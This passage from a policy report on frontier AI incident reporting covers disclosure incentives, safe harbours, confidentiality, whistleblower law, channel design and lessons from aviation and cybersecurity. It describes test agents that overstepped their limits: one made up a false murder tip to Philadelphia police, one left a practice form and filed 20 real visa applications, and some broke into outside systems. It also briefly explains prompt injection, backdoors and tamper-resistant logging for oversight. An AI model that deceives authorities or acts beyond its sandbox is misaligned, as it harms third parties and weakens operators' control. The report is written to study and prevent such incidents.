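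Compulsory disclosure may discourage developers from investigating risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that decide how much to find out about the dangers of their products. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what the firms already know, but firms learn more when they may withhold bad news, so a voluntary system can sometimes leave society better off. The same holds if firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, firms pay for the harm in any case and do not care whether consumers know about the risk, so the two rules have the same effect.

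Kolt and colleagues raise the same worry about AI, that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Requiring developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results works for dangers that regulators already know how to test for, but less well for unexpected ones, which a developer finds only if its staff are curious and free to look.

### When rivals benefit

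Disclosure theory deals with a seller and a buyer, but when developers share information with one another, each can take without giving. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this problem among firms that exchange what they learn about protecting their computers. In the model, a firm that receives such information spends less on its own security and may still be better protected, because each level of security costs less to reach. But if nothing enforces the agreement, each firm does best by using the others' information and sending none, and all of them then invest too little in security.

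Frontier developers are tempted to learn about jailbreaks from others without sharing their own findings. When one company pays testers to find a jailbreak and reports it, every competitor with the same weakness benefits from the warning. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive any. They also suggest a deposit that each developer pays on joining and gets back in stages if it takes part in good faith. These rules would keep out companies that only want to receive information. A member could still report trivial findings and hold back important ones, so someone has to judge the quality of the contributions.

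Some information may be harmful for rivals to have. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the teams know one another's skill and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead in skill, because any more safety would risk losing the race. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

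If two such teams each have a skill level equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their levels differ by one third on average. The average chance of disaster is therefore two thirds when both skill levels are public. When neither team knows any skill level, including its own, each team's best choice is a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

The model covers only knowledge of capabilities. It has no regulator, and no team can tell another how to make its AI safer without giving up much. The result is a reason to keep rivals from following one another's progress, but not a reason to withhold a warning about a jailbreak. Kolt and colleagues make a similar distinction. Under their scheme, governments receive details of training and forthcoming models, while other developers receive only information on risks, incidents and precautions. They admit that the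 two kinds of information overlap, since a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a precaution and an improvement to the product.

Under the model, Amodei's proposal that developers slow down together also has a difficulty, because the evidence companies would need from one another could reveal how close the race is. An outside evaluator who confirmed only that a company was keeping to the agreement would reveal less.

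### What would make a firm report?

Suppose a firm discovers a failure nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost 10 in legal fees, lost customers and staff time. Silence costs nothing unless someone else discovers the failure, in which case the firm loses 30. If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence has an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the firm stays silent.

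Either of two changes could reverse the choice. A safe harbour, meaning a legal promise either to reduce the penalty or not to use a good-faith report against the reporter, might cut the cost of reporting to 4. Or better logs, auditors or protected employees might raise the chance of discovery to 40%, and with it the expected cost of silence to 12. Without a safe harbour, the firm reports once the chance of discovery exceeds one third.

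These two measures differ in how they affect the firm's care before a failure. When a failure happens, the firm will either report it or stay silent, whichever costs less, so the failure costs the firm the lower of the two amounts.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | The firm's choice | Cost of a failure to the firm |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| No protection, 20% chance of discovery | 10 | 6 | Silence | 6 |
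| Broad safe harbour, 20% chance | 4 | 6 | Report | 4 |
| No protection, 40% chance | 10 | 12 | Report | 10 |
| Narrow safe harbour, 25% chance | 7 | 7.5 | Report | 7 |

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and lowers the chance of a failure from 30% to 10%. At the start it saves the firm 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the firm buys it. Under the broad safe harbour it saves only 0.8, so the firm doesn't. The regulator then receives more reports, but partly because there are more failures to report. With a 40% chance of discovery, the precaution saves 2, so it is worth buying again. It is also worth buying under the combination in the last row, where it saves 1.4, and that combination requires only a small improvement in detection.

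Rivals' behaviour can also change the result. If half of the original reporting cost comes from customers switching to competitors that don't report, a rule requiring every company to report would cut the cost from 10 to 5. The firm would then prefer to report even without any legal leniency.

The example leaves out a firm's choice of whether to look for failures, which Polinsky and Shavell studied. A firm that expects a heavy penalty for concealing a failure can avoid the penalty by never finding out, unless the law also punishes it for not looking.

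### Safe harbours

AI developers had no general safe harbour for incident reports in autumn 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers pilot one to encourage early and candid reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk also suggested safe harbours, to bring risks to light in time for someone to act. Kolt and colleagues point to existing versions in environmental and financial regulation. Pilots have also long had limited immunity when they report their own mistakes.

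The main objection is the loss of deterrence shown in the table. How serious this is depends on what the promise covers. A law could waive the fine for a late discovery but keep the penalty for recklessness, or it could refuse protection to a company that reports a problem only after a journalist asks about it. Kolt and colleagues would also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would stop a company from gaining protection with a misleading account.

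Victims also object that they may lose the best available evidence of what went wrong if a court may not see the report. A narrower safe harbour would exclude only the report and leave the underlying logs, emails and test results open to the court. This helps victims only if they know the records exist and the company has kept them. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve. Such a rule would make the narrower safe harbour much fairer to victims, but it would also protect the company less, because a good lawyer could rebuild most of the report from the logs.

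Piloting a safe harbour seems sensible, since nobody knows how far fear of lawsuits, rather than of embarrassment or competition, keeps AI developers from sharing what they know. A safe harbour would not protect them from embarrassment if a report became public.

### Confidentiality

Confidentiality addresses more of developers' fears than a safe harbour does, because it limits reputational damage, loss of secrets and leaks. Some AI reports already have this protection. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary that does not name companies.

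Federal agencies have a more general exemption under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets them withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can qualify if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that volunteers an incident report to an agency could often rely on this exemption, but it would have no guarantee in advance that the exemption would cover every part of the report.

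Removing the company's name gives limited protection. Only a few companies train frontier models, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a reader may recognise a developer by the tests it describes. They would therefore give anonymous versions mainly to competitors and outside experts, and named versions to trusted government bodies.

Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the developer fixed the problem and whether the authority did its job. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this trade-off for evaluators who work inside a company. If nothing about a review becomes public, developers may be more willing to host it, but they face no public pressure to act on serious findings. Evaluators could instead announce the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates without the findings, so the public would know that the review took place but not whether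 the model passed. For fuller disclosure, they could publish a report after giving the company a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while keeping control of the text.

The workshop participants preferred to share general lessons from risk models widely and reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. This addresses misuse better than public trust, because the people with the least information would still have to rely on those with more. An authority could at least publish how many reports it received and how many led to a change. These figures would give attackers no useful detail, and the public could see if reports were not leading to changes.

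### Antitrust clearance

American antitrust law does not bar competitors from discussing safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and in 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can ask the department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer doesn't stop a private party from suing, and one that wins can recover three times its damages.

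No comparable clearance covers AI safety information as a whole. The 2015 American law on cybersecurity sharing contains an antitrust exemption, but only for data on cyber threats, so it would not cover a warning that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Developers have so far shared only a narrow range of information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the Frontier Model Forum's agreement as limited to national security and public safety. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. None of these categories requires members to mention prices or customers. The Institute adds that it is unclear how members have implemented or used the agreement,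 so outsiders cannot easily confirm that they stay within its limits.

A wider antitrust exemption could protect collusion. Companies that want less competition could agree to delay an expensive product and call the delay a precaution. An agreement to slow down would be particularly hard to judge, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether it reduces danger or just raises profits. Permission to share specified facts, such as a jailbreak and its fix, is easier to defend than permission to agree on what to build or when. Officials could attend the companies' meetings and inspect the minutes. An exemption that expired after a few years would force Congress to review how companies had used it.

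### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection makes it riskier for a firm to stay silent about a failure, because any employee who knows about it might tell someone. It doesn't change the drawbacks of reporting.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose dangers or violations of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 goes beyond California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, because it also covers dangers that break no law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and inform officers and directors of reports at least every quarter. Employees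 can sue to stop retaliation and can recover their legal fees if they win.

The statute protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds a problem may have to rely on the general law, as may a contractor, if the law treats him as an employee at all. The statute covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not disclosures to a newspaper.

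Those limits respond to the usual objection that an employee may be mistaken or aggrieved, and may reveal trade secrets or dangerous details while trying to help. They do not address the risk that managers who fear disclosure may tell fewer colleagues about a problem or discourage staff from writing it down, which would weaken both the company's own investigation and any later one. A working internal channel reduces this risk, because most employees have less reason to go outside the company if someone inside is listening.

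At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Obernolte and Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or substantial dangers to the public. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as the FRONTIER Act. The EU's AI Act extends the existing EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Protection there depends on a breach of the rules, while California's law also covers dangers that no rule forbids.

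## What must a reporting channel contain before it works?

A developer with every legal protection may still fail to warn anyone because its staff don't recognise an event as reportable or nobody reads their reports. Two episodes that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 show how much must be decided before a reporting channel can work.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an automated test on 18 July. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone matching the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

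In the other episode, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. Hoefer recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

### What counts as reportable

Without a definition of a reportable event, each company decides for itself which failures matter, and nobody can compare the results. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train or test AI agents. The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to the National Law Review, the term covers "significant uninstructed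 actions" by one or more agents that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures for defining the task's scope or ensuring human oversight.

Whether the visa forms count as a reportable incident depends on the definition. SecurityWeek reports that CISA, in an earlier exercise with industry, focused on incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, connected systems or the information on them. The State Department said its systems were never compromised, so Anthropic would probably have had nothing to report under that definition. A definition based on harm would also have excluded the forms. Under the October definition, they look like a control incident, because the model moved from the practice environment to a live government process.

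The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Someone applying the definition must decide whether an implicit policy forbade lying to the police, whether a single tip that went to spam was "significant", and whether an agent that makes up its own tasks on request can act "uninstructed". A sensible reader would probably count the tip, but a company that didn't want to report it could find a reason to exclude it. Published examples of borderline cases would make that harder.

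The agencies also define a near miss in terms of a control incident, so "near" means close to a breach of control, which may be far from any harm. If the model had opened the live visa form but the test had ended before it submitted anything, that would have been a near miss. The 20 applications it submitted count as a control incident, although they hurt nobody. An agent that causes serious damage while doing exactly what its operator asked falls outside both definitions.

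Actions that an attacker causes also fall outside the definition. If hidden text on a web page had told the model to apply for a visa, a trick known as prompt injection, the agencies would treat the application as instructed by an adversary. They treat actions by a model with an intentional backdoor the same way. The distinction is useful to engineers because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different repair from one that breaks its limits unprompted.

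In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the exclusion is a blind spot for the organisations such agents affect. His company has a commercial interest in those organisations' worries, but the objection is a strong one. A visa officer sees the same false application whether or not hidden text played a part, and a developer may need weeks to find out. It makes more sense to apply the exclusion when sorting reports than when deciding whether to send one.

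### Who reports, and when the clock starts

If a channel doesn't specify who should report, each organisation can assume that another has sent the report. The October practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, although they may also apply to deployers. One test can involve a developer, an outside evaluator and a cloud provider, each with part of the evidence. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests with the evaluation company Irregular, the Office of Representative Casar asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual activity. It asked again, saying Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. It also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

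Contracts can settle some of this beforehand. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST later summarised their views in Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants wanted contracts to include clauses on incident notification, evidence and audit rights, because vendors may control the technical records an investigator needs. The summary collects practitioners' opinions and does not measure how often contracts lack such clauses.

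The channel must also specify which event starts the reporting deadline. Anthropic dated its discovery of the Philadelphia tip to 28 September, and the police said they heard about it on 7 October. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said Anthropic contacted it on 9 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
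|---|---|---:|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic contacts the Super Intelligence Force and publishes its report | 83 |

Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident, which reflects how well it watched its tests, and another nine days to give notice, which reflects how fast it investigated and how willing it was to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within seven days of discovery would have brought the warning forward by only two days. The visa forms from May went undetected for longer, roughly four months or more, given that the White House statement also puts the discovery of the government incidents in late September.

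A deadline that runs from discovery also depends on the company to report the discovery date honestly. The police have their own record of when the tip arrived and when Anthropic called, but the discovery date comes from Anthropic, and the White House statement repeats what the company told it. Nothing suggests the date is wrong, but a less honest company could claim to have discovered an incident later than it did. A log of when the first alert appeared and who opened it would make a false date harder to claim.

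A company can also delay discovering an incident by not looking for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which describes another Anthropic search, points out that Europe's reporting duties begin only when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out is expensive. A channel could therefore require developers to search their test records at fixed intervals. A monthly search that recognised the false tip would have cut the 72 days to about a month at most.

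### What the report contains

Officials can't count similar failures or notice a pattern if every developer describes them differently. Kolt and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 order required "information, reports, or records" without specifying what these had to contain or what form they should take. Participants in the NIST workshop asked for common report formats and consistent terms. NIST plans to revise its guidance on incident response and to examine what logging and information sharing AI requires, but it has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

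In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common format for incident reports, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system involved. Governments can use the format while keeping their own laws on who must report, so regulators could compare cases across countries. But the OECD defines an incident by the harm an AI system leads to, and regulators could record little on a form designed for harm if the case were 20 unprocessed visa applications.

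In voluntary reports on control incidents, the three agencies want developers to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which system it compromised. For the visa case, the report would describe the practice form, how it failed and how the model reached the live site. A report that said only "20 invalid applications, no breach" would be accurate but would not help another developer prevent a similar incident.

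Explaining an incident takes time, so a channel that demands everything at once will get late or wrong reports. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an older rule for breaches at federal agencies, avoided this by requiring first notice within one hour and leaving the analysis of causes to the end of the process. For the Philadelphia tip, a first notice would have needed little more than the time of submission, the text and a statement that a machine had made it up.

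Lawyers may influence the later, fuller account. The National Law Review notes that the October practices do not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate to preserve that protection. Companies that follow this advice may write a careful account for the agencies and keep a separate, candid one private.

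### Logs and tracing

Without records, a report about an AI agent may be impossible to check. Engineers can often repeat a fault in ordinary software, but workshop participants warned that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. Rerunning the visa test, for example, might produce no visa application. The agencies therefore recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it used and how it reasoned. They also want developers to keep the model's weights, the test environment and records of actions that the system blocked, as far as the investigation requires.

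The agent should have no access to these logs, and its own explanation of events needs checking. The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and they want models from a different family to cross-check them. The Mitiga executive adds that the affected organisation's logs provide evidence the agent did not write. In Philadelphia, the police had a record of the tip arriving at 11:27 p.m. and could compare that record with Anthropic's account.

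Logs also contain other people's information. Workshop participants described a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive details in them. Deleting logs quickly protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence before anyone knows they need it. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, the record of the police tip would have disappeared on 17 August, six weeks before the company found it. A retention period should therefore be longer than the usual delay in detection, and there should be tight limits on who can read the records.

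To trace an action, someone has to connect its effects to a particular model and operator. The Philadelphia tip reached the police as an anonymous message because the model had left the name and contact fields blank, and linking it to Claude required Anthropic's records. Victims who can't trace an action don't know whom to call and may not even realise that an AI system was involved.

Workshop participants wanted better ways to trace an action through a chain of agents and services. In a talk there, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to list each AI system's accounts, access keys and data flows before anything goes wrong. Developers could also have test agents identify their operator to every website they visit, as search engines' crawlers do. If the network equipment added this identification, the agent could not leave it out.

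### Who may see which part

If every recipient must get the whole report, developers will put very little in it. One solution is "differential disclosure", Kolt and colleagues' proposal to give governments and rival developers different information. Their scheme also includes independent experts from universities and civil society, whom many other proposals omit, to advise both governments and developers. The examples below come from their proposed lists for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

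| Type of information | Cybersecurity example | Biosecurity example | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Locations of the data centres for training | All biology-related training data | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Full report on a theft of model weights | Tests of whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
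| Precautions | Security standards and staff screening | Identity checks on users who want risky biological capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

A safety incident report under this scheme would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Developers could also send evidence of dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies.

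The three types of information reflect commercial sensitivity more than danger. Competitors would not learn where a company's data centres are, but they could learn that its model can explain how to make a pathogen. Kolt and colleagues recognise that recipients might misuse the information, and they would admit only experts who can keep it secure, but the most dangerous findings could still go to the most organisations.

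Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing: A Zoning Taxonomy for Precursory Capabilities*, grade information by danger. They break a dangerous capability down into precursors, lesser abilities that serve as early warnings, and place each in a zone according to how close it is to a "red line", where the full capability lies. Developers would tell a government AI safety institute about a precursor as soon as their internal tests revealed it, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly in zones closer to the red line, and could classify it if necessary. It would also exchange findings with institutes in other countries, using existing arrangements for classified material.

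This scheme helps determine whether disclosure should follow a fixed schedule or depend on what a model can do, a question Kolt and colleagues leave open. But it requires agreement on which abilities come before a dangerous one, and a model might acquire the dangerous one without first showing the expected precursors. The two schemes can also work together, with one determining who receives a type of information and the other how tightly they must guard it.

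The police tip needs no classification, but the same principle applies. The police need the transcript and the times. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, needs the model's version and instructions. Other developers need only the lesson that a list of forbidden actions omitted forms. Anthropic's public report did not name the outside organisations. The company said some of them had asked not to be named, although the Philadelphia police then identified themselves.

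### Secure transfer and storage

A report on a dangerous capability may be worth stealing. Kolt and colleagues want developers to protect such information in transit as carefully as they do inside the company. If a channel offers only ordinary email, developers will either expose their most sensitive reports or not send them.

The recipient must then store the reports safely, which government agencies can fail to do. In May 2026 a reporter told CISA that keys to its cloud systems and other internal information were in a public code repository, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Changing the keys took longer than CISA had expected. The episode involved no AI incident reports, but CISA is one of the agencies developers may have to report to.

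A central store of reports lets analysts compare developers and notice when the same control fails at several of them. It also puts every developer's weaknesses in one place, so a single theft could expose them all. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies could each receive the reports in their own field. This limits the damage from a theft but makes it harder to spot patterns across fields.

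As a compromise, the central store could hold only a short description of each event, while developers keep the logs and attack methods. Each developer could also send a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Officials who later asked for the logs could then check that they were unchanged, but would still depend on the developer not to lose them.

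### Who sorts the reports, who acts, and what comes back

The usual objection to a broad trigger is that unsorted reports can pile up until nobody notices the urgent ones. This is a serious concern because near misses may far outnumber incidents. But leaving near misses out also loses information. Hoefer observes that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once.

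The number of serious events an office finds can depend heavily on how it sorts reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose 16 serious events happen in a month. Under a narrow trigger, the office receives 20 reports covering 10 of these events, and its staff read them all. Under a broad trigger, it receives 400 reports covering all 16 events, but the staff can read only 100. If they choose reports at random, they will find 4 serious events on average, fewer than the 10 they found under the narrow trigger. If they use a severity score that places 90% of the serious events among the top 100 reports, they will find about 14.

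A broad trigger is therefore worth having only if the office can sort the reports. The October practices include severity scoring, and a common scale would let an office rank reports from different companies. Developers could also report control incidents immediately and send near misses in a monthly summary. Developers may score their own failures too leniently, so the office should also read a random sample of the low-scoring reports.

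A report can get lost if the sender doesn't know where to take it. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found the exposed keys and sent nine notification emails that went unanswered before the reporter contacted CISA. CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Its platform for reporting vulnerabilities was for flaws affecting the broader community, not for problems at CISA. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to handle vulnerability reports separately from customer support and to acknowledge them within two or three business days.

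AI developers could face similar confusion. Under the October practices, they should first meet their legal reporting duties, including those to CISA, and then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Separately, the Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. If a single entry point forwarded each report to the right agency, developers would not have to guess where to send it.

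Someone must then have the authority and skill to act on the reports, or the reports will only be filed. Kolt and colleagues look for government recipients that can protect the information, understand it and respond to it impartially. In the Philadelphia case, the developer, Anthropic, could fix the problem itself. It ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. If a developer refused to make such a change, the voluntary practices would not give CAISSI or the NSA the power to order it.

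Affected organisations may also need to act, so the agencies want developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. They recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the people responding at those organisations, who can then look for other traces of the agent in their own records. The Philadelphia police met Anthropic's representatives the day after hearing about the tip, and said they found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says developers should also share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

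The last step is a reply to the sender, which the October practices described in the National Law Review do not guarantee. In a useful reply, the agency would confirm that someone had read the report and say whether other developers had seen the same failure. It would later explain what it had done about the problem. In the visa form case, CAISSI could tell Anthropic whether agents elsewhere had also turned to live websites when a practice page failed to load. Anthropic could not learn this from its own logs, and the answer would help it decide whether to repair one test or redesign them all.

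## What do aviation, cybersecurity, finance and medicine show about reporting systems?

A reply shows that somebody read a report, but not whether the report made anything safer. Older reporting systems have run for decades, and most publish how many reports they receive, which shows that people take part. Evidence that the reports prevented accidents, attacks or crimes is much harder to find.

### Aviation

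The American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created because a warning reached only one airline. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514, which killed all 92 people on board that December. The pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for telling other airlines (NASA, 2021).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, opened a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA received the reports. Since April 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. The FAA funds the programme and grants immunity.

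Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can all report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which gives them limited immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violation in the previous five years and must send the report within ten days of the breach, or of when they should have noticed it. Few pilots can know by then whether the FAA will catch them, so reporting is an easy precaution against a penalty.

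Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter, return the part of the form that has their name, and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, they send an anonymous alert to an organisation that can fix it. Reports that receive full analysis go into a public database.

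Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total has passed two million. By contrast, the FAA's first programme received few if any reports, which suggests that it matters a great deal who receives them. But AOPA's account also credits an FAA official who insisted on strong immunity incentives, so comparing the two programmes cannot show how much each change contributed.

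The evidence that NASA's aviation reporting system has an effect consists mainly of individual fixes. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a stretch of pavement for an active area. After another, an FAA office agreed to correct charts that disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern. NASA, which has no authority to make anyone act on an alert, chose these examples itself.

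By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Its figures imply that the rate fell from about one alert per 190 reports before 2014 to one per 600 over the next ten years. Perhaps airports have already fixed the obvious hazards, or more crews now report the same event. The analysts may also be short of time. In an older article by InvestigateWest, the reporting system's director said that its funding had been flat since 1997, and that staff reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

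None of this measures how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation equipment and training improved over the same period, so the safety record alone can't show how much ASRS contributed. The government has more recently asked pilots how effective they think the system is, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

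The number of reports doesn't measure danger. Air traffic controllers supplied about 1% of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System until 2009, when a separate protected programme for controllers began sending NASA copies of its reports. Their share rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Controllers had become more willing to report, so the increase didn't show that they were making more errors.

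Frontier AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects individuals, who can report without asking their employer. An AI incident report usually comes from a company, which has lawyers and shareholders to consider. Removing names hides one pilot among many thousands but does little to disguise a developer.

ASRS can destroy the original reports because most of the hazards they describe can still be inspected. An analyst who reads about a confusing taxiway can ask the airport to look at it, and the repair will help pilots for years. An AI developer may have replaced a model before anyone finishes analysing its failure, and may be unable to reproduce the failure. An AI incident reporting system modelled on ASRS would therefore have to keep technical records that ASRS would discard, which makes anonymity harder to promise.

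Aviation analysts can also sort reports by familiar causes, such as fatigue, time pressure or poor communication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to the lack of a rigorous science for evaluating AI. Without agreed causes, two analysts might put the same AI failure in different categories.

### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to share signs of cyberattacks, and ways of stopping them, with the government and one another. Sharing is voluntary, but a company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. If it follows the law's procedures, it is protected from liability. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the other protections: an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of commercial information, preservation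 of legal privilege, and precedence over conflicting state law.

These protections have lapsed twice. The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in the agreement that ended that autumn's government shutdown. It lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, until President Trump signed a retroactive extension. Congress then extended it through a temporary budget measure, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The Act was still in force at the start of December 2026, but was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress acted. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date on 23 November.

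The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul. Paul will support a long extension only with new limits on CISA, an agency he accuses of threatening free speech. The dispute could end the protection for companies that share threat data, even though it has little to do with whether they should share it.

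The best evidence on the Act concerns Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA set up in 2016 to pass threat data between computers in real time. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed the service several times, and the figures below come from the 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participating organisations | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
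|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants in CISA's information-sharing service fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, although the legal protections stayed the same. The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach by CISA. Legal protection may have been necessary for sharing, but it was not enough to keep most organisations in the service.

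The volume of data depended on very few participants. It collapsed in 2022 largely because one federal agency stopped sharing, citing what The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes as unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 because one private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Without that platform, the collection would have received about 545,000 entries, only slightly more than the 514,000 it received the year before.

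High volume also did not guarantee useful data. An earlier review, by DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. CISA officials later told the inspector general that participants struggled to find the indicators relevant to their industry, and that some avoided unsorted data entirely. Many commercial security products could not read the latest data format. CISA has since added a score that helps users judge which indicators to trust.

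The inspector general asked 135 participants for their opinion of the service, and only ten replied. All ten were private organisations, and those interviewed called the service useful and effective. Satisfied users are more likely to answer such a request, so these replies are weak evidence of what the other 125 thought.

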